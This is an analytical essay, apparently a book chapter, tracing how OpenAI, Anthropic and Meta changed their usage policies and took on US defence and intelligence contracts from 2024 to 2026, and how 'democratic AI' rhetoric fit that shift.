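OpenAI's old policy had banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. The new one barred users from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). An army could now use ChatGPT to write code or process orders, as long as it did not use it to develop or operate weapons.

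OpenAI first said it had wanted to make its rules clearer and easier to read. A spokesperson then added that the company wanted to do some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Army Technology reported that the old wording had left it unclear whether OpenAI could do this. The company did not mention China or democracy.

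OpenAI could have made an exception for cyberdefence and kept the rest of its ban on military use, blunt as it was. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written about these risks with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasised obeying the law, and that a lot of weapons work is lawful. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman thought it left room for OpenAI to support military operations, provided it had no direct part in developing weapons. The Anduril deal eleven months later largely fit her description.

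Despite the old ban, Pentagon officials experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2023, according to unnamed sources who spoke to WIRED. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relayed their account.

On 13 June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, to its board. The appointment did not change who could use OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2024) gave only cybersecurity reasons for it, saying he would help protect the company's model weights and training computers and advise on how AI could defend hospitals, schools and banks from hackers. This explanation is believable, because Altman's proposals six weeks later began with preventing the theft of model weights. A former NSA director would also be useful to a company that wanted to sell to the government,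 though OpenAI did not mention this.

Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy the same month, letting selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law allowed it, for example to find human traffickers, uncover sabotage campaigns or give early warning of military action. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious hacking. Anthropic hoped that early warnings would open "a window for diplomacy", and wrote that AI could help elected governments promote peace and security, but it didn't name a rival.

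OpenAI removed its general ban on military use but kept a narrower one, so new military uses were allowed unless they broke a remaining rule. Anthropic kept its general rules and listed exceptions, which meant it had to agree to each new use. The Pentagon objected to this kind of control in 2026.

### From democratic leadership to logistics

In his *National Security Memorandum on AI* of 24 October 2024, President Biden warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" unless it worked with industry to put AI to use. He gave defence and intelligence officials 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. Within 210 days the group had to recommend changes to the purchasing rules, including simpler procedures for companies without experienced contracting teams. Biden also told officials to speed up permits for data centres and to protect civil liberties when using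 AI.

This was an invitation to young AI companies from a customer who had been talking about falling behind. A week earlier, Fortune (2024) had reported that OpenAI was already quietly pitching its products to the military.

OpenAI (2024) published a statement on national security the same day as the memorandum. The company argued that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development" because AI can either strengthen democratic values or undermine them. For the same reason, it said, countries with those values should understand how AI can "protect people, deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict". It added that some national security uses fit its mission.

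The belief that democracies should lead in AI doesn't by itself justify military work, because a country can lead in developing AI without its army using any. Deterrence could provide the missing justification, since a lead in AI deters a rival only if the leading country's armed forces can use it. Amodei had made a similar argument two weeks earlier, but OpenAI mentioned deterrence once and moved on to examples.

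OpenAI gave mild examples of its work with government agencies: it was helping DARPA defend computer networks, the US Agency for International Development was using ChatGPT to reduce paperwork, and Los Alamos National Laboratory was a partner in bioscience research. It might later help with logistics, translation, summaries and the study of civilian harm. Its rules still prohibited using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and each proposed partnership would go through a formal review.

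OpenAI's argument could therefore justify much more than the uses it listed. Someone who agreed that democracies should use AI to deter adversaries, and was reassured by examples such as translation, had no obvious reason to object when the company turned to air defence six weeks later. Google used a nearly identical sentence about democracies the following February, when it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

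### Llama in two armies

Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses, but anyone could download the model. On 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers had adapted an early version of Llama to gather intelligence and help with operational decisions. Some of the six were from the People's Liberation Army's leading research academy, and they named the adapted model ChatBIT. Two other researchers, at a state aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

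Meta said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce the ban. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, because they had added only 100,000 military dialogue records, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most models. Reuters couldn't confirm what ChatBIT was able to do or whether the army had put it into service. Zuckerberg had argued that July that Chinese spies would steal closed models anyway, but these researchers used a model that Meta had released openly.

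Three days after the Reuters report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations. Mobile World Live pointed out that Meta still prohibited everyone else from using Llama for military purposes.

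Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that China was racing to develop its own open models. He thought the world would settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, and that an American one would be better for democracies. He did not mention the Chinese researchers. Meta can hardly have arranged 14 partnerships in three days, so the Reuters report probably didn't cause the change, though it may have affected when Meta announced it.

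The Chinese project did make Meta's old rule look foolish, because if the Chinese army ignores a ban on military use and the Pentagon's contractors obey it, the ban holds back only the Americans. That is a good reason to lift it for American forces, but it doesn't justify continuing to publish models that the Chinese army can download. Clegg's argument about standards doesn't address that problem.

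### Palantir and Anduril

On 7 November Anthropic joined Amazon and Palantir, a data company with many military and intelligence customers, to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. Anthropic had already made two Claude models available through Amazon's marketplace for intelligence agencies. Agencies could now use Claude inside Palantir's software, on a system approved for secret data. Anthropic and Palantir listed uses such as finding patterns in large amounts of data and reviewing documents, and said that officials would keep their authority to make decisions. They announced no change to Anthropic's bans on weapons and disinformation.

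Nobody mentioned China or democracy in the announcement, although Amodei had called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" less than four weeks earlier. Anthropic's head of sales wrote about better analysis and greater efficiency, and Palantir's technology chief promised the government an "asymmetric AI advantage".

On 4 December 2024, OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data on drones and help soldiers detect, assess and respond to attacks faster. Their announcement, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), described an "accelerating race between the United States and China" and warned that adversaries without a commitment to freedom and democracy might overtake America. Anduril also posted "America needs to win" on X, according to The Washington Times (2024).

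This was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's October statement that its rules prohibited destroying property, since a system that helps shoot down a drone does help destroy property. The company presumably read the ban as covering attacks but not defence, though it hadn't said so in October. Anduril and OpenAI also listed "legacy manned platforms", or older crewed aircraft, among the threats to troops, but said the partnership would focus on unmanned aircraft.

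In internal messages seen by the *Washington Post* and summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, OpenAI employees asked how the company would stop anyone from using the technology against piloted aircraft. One said the company was downplaying the implications of working with a weapons manufacturer. Executives replied that the work was purely defensive, that democratically elected governments needed advanced technology, and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees pointed out that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

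### Which came first

If the companies used race rhetoric to prepare people for military contracts, the rhetoric should have come before the contracts, and executives should have used it to answer objections. OpenAI's conduct from October 2024 onwards fits this pattern fairly well. The company published a principle with mild examples, signed a deal with a weapons maker six weeks later, and answered its critics with the argument that democracies must win the AI race.

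OpenAI removed its ban on military use more than six months before Altman's article, saying it wanted to make its policy clearer. It gave no warning of the change and tried not to draw attention to it. The company's interest in defence therefore came before Altman's best-known public argument that democracies should lead in AI. OpenAI seems to have adopted that argument as its military work became harder to describe as cybersecurity.

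At Anthropic, by contrast, the argument came before the defence work. Amodei spoke to senators about securing the chip supply chain in July 2023, nearly a year before the company made exceptions for intelligence agencies. One would expect this order if belief in the contest led Anthropic to defence work. The company also left the argument out of its Palantir announcement, and it would surely have included it if it had relied on the argument to win sales.

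Money explains little of the companies' move into defence work in 2024. Anduril and OpenAI did not disclose the value of their deal, according to Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024), and Meta gave Llama away for free. Most of the uses that Anthropic and Meta described involved sorting documents and data. Selling to banks and insurers would probably have been an easier way to bring in revenue quickly.

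The awards grew larger in 2025. Anthropic said its agreement with the Defense Department was worth up to $200 million. Even the full amount would have covered 4 per cent of the $5 billion that The Information estimated OpenAI might lose in 2024. By early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI also had Pentagon contracts.

Early contracts can be worth more to a company than the government pays for them, though. Once a company has security approval and its software is in daily use, a competitor will find it hard to replace. The phrase "land grab" in the title of Hays (2024), *The new 'land grab' for AI companies*, fits this situation because people in a land grab care more about owning the land than about the first harvest. Executives may have been thinking about the contracts of 2030, so the small sums of 2024 don't show that they were indifferent to money.

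The US government, as a customer, was partly responsible for this shift. The Pentagon was trying out OpenAI's models before the company permitted it. Biden's memorandum linked easier contracts to the fear of falling behind, so executives who repeated that fear were partly agreeing with a buyer.

### Anthropic's two limits

By 2026 Anthropic was deeply involved in national security work. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company had built models called Claude Gov for agencies that handle classified information, and that it expected the models to help with operations and strategic planning. In October 2025, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Anthropic was planning to let military customers conduct cyber operations with Claude as long as a person stayed involved. It was the first of the four AI companies with Pentagon contracts to get clearance for classified systems.

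The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of the models it bought. Anthropic wanted more control, partly because its leaders worried that soldiers might rely on the technology where it was unreliable, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. By February 2026 the disagreement had narrowed to two uses Anthropic would not accept: mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," Amodei said, as quoted by The American Bazaar (2026).

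The Pentagon stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. Trump told the rest of the government to phase out the company's products within six months. The label was potentially worse than losing the contract, because it could also discourage Pentagon contractors from using Claude.

The refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than anything he wrote about China. An executive who talked about autocracies only to win contracts would have accepted the terms, and so might one who cared only about staying ahead of China. The refusal also matches the limit he had proposed a month earlier on democracies' own use of AI.

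Anthropic did benefit from its refusal. Its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts, and an OpenAI employee told CNN that many colleagues "really respect" the company for refusing. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on these benefits when it refused. It may have expected the Pentagon to back down, and so thought it was taking a smaller risk than the one it ended up facing.

Anthropic refused to loosen its rules about what the army could do with its models, but it did loosen its rules about the models themselves in response to competition. Axios reported that around the same time, the company weakened its promise to delay models that might cause a catastrophe. It would now delay them only while it believed it had "a significant lead".

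### OpenAI's agreement

On the evening of 26 February, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was seeking its own deal with the Pentagon, according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The next morning he told CNBC that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and he criticised the Pentagon for threatening to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private companies' production. He announced the deal later that day, a few hours after telling a staff meeting that it was close, Fortune (2026) reported.

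One of OpenAI's safeguards was that its models would run only in the cloud, not on computers inside weapons. According to an Atlantic report relayed by Hvylya, Anthropic had rejected the same compromise because it thought modern military systems had blurred that distinction. A drone with a good connection, for example, can follow instructions from a distant data centre.

Many of OpenAI's staff objected. Before the announcement, 96 of them had signed a letter asking their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Gizmodo. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned on principle. On 2 March Altman said OpenAI had revised the contract. In the new wording,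 which OpenAI published, the Pentagon accepted that it could not deliberately track Americans, even with personal data it had bought. The addition didn't mention autonomous weapons, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2.

CNN's report also suggests that opinion inside OpenAI had changed since the Anduril deal. A current employee said that many colleagues accepted the need to support the government as the United States competed with China, but felt that the company had rushed the contract. Employees had questioned in 2024 whether OpenAI should work with a weapons maker, but by 2026 many were arguing about limits and procedure. Two years of hearing about the race may have helped persuade them, though OpenAI had also grown, and people who disliked military work may have left or never applied.

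The agreement's practical limits are still hard to judge. In September The Intercept (2026) described a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that rarely decline a request. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase was not in any active contract with the company. His statement does not rule out that an earlier contract included the phrase, or that a current one calls for the same thing in other words.

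### Two meanings of "democratic AI"

The companies had spoken about democratic AI since 2024 without having to say whether they meant AI controlled by a democratic government or AI that operates under democratic limits. Someone comparing the United States with China can mean both, since an American system seems to fit either definition. The difference became clear when an elected government wanted to use AI in ways that a company considered undemocratic.

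On the first meaning, the Pentagon had a strong case. Voters elect the president and Congress writes the laws, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company's chief executive can forbid uses of its AI that the law permits, a private citizen is partly deciding how the country defends itself. Even Aschenbrenner, who strongly wanted to win the race, thought no chief executive should have such power.

Supporters of limits can reply that the law is often slow to change. A rule that lets officials buy personal data may have done little harm when only people could read the data, but AI could combine millions of such records into a file on every citizen. Altman had also said that an authoritarian government with a lead in AI would spy on its own people. If the United States won the race but did the same, its citizens would suffer some of the harm that winning was supposed to prevent.

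Neither meaning is enough, because government control alone would let a majority use AI against its opponents, and limits chosen by a company last only as long as its managers want them to. Legislation would be better than either, because elected representatives would set the limits and every supplier would have to follow them. Both companies could accept that in principle, but the Pentagon needed an answer before Congress had passed such a law.

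OpenAI tried to reconcile the two meanings on 8 July 2026, when it published principles for its national security work and explained them in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). It wrote in the principles that democratic institutions, not unaccountable regimes or "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. But it also kept its own limits, saying it would not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law and oversight.

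These limits do not exclude offensive operations or helping to choose targets. OpenAI rejected the distinction between offence and defence, which its executives had used to defend the Anduril deal. The limits also allow a weapon to select and attack a target without a person approving each step, as long as people have made an informed decision about the type of target, the area and the time limit. OpenAI said that the restrictions in its Pentagon contract, including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, were consistent with these principles. But the principles do not ban that use outright, so they would let the company agree to looser terms in a future contract.

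OpenAI was also flexible about which governments could be partners. It gave priority to those that share its values, but acknowledged that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For these allies, it could consider strategic alignment along with human rights and oversight. This comes close to conceding the point that OpenAI's employees had made in 2024 about authoritarian allies. If such governments can qualify, how democratic a customer is matters less than the name "democratic AI" suggests.

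Anthropic had a similar problem of judgment, since it decided for itself which agencies could have exceptions to its rules. But in the March 2026 version of *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, it said it would consider how much "independent and democratic oversight" an agency had, and it still prohibited domestic surveillance.

Limits on classified work depend on someone being able to see how officials use the models, and OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes see little. In August, *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced that the company would offer oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products. Some officials may therefore use OpenAI's models when checking how the government uses them.
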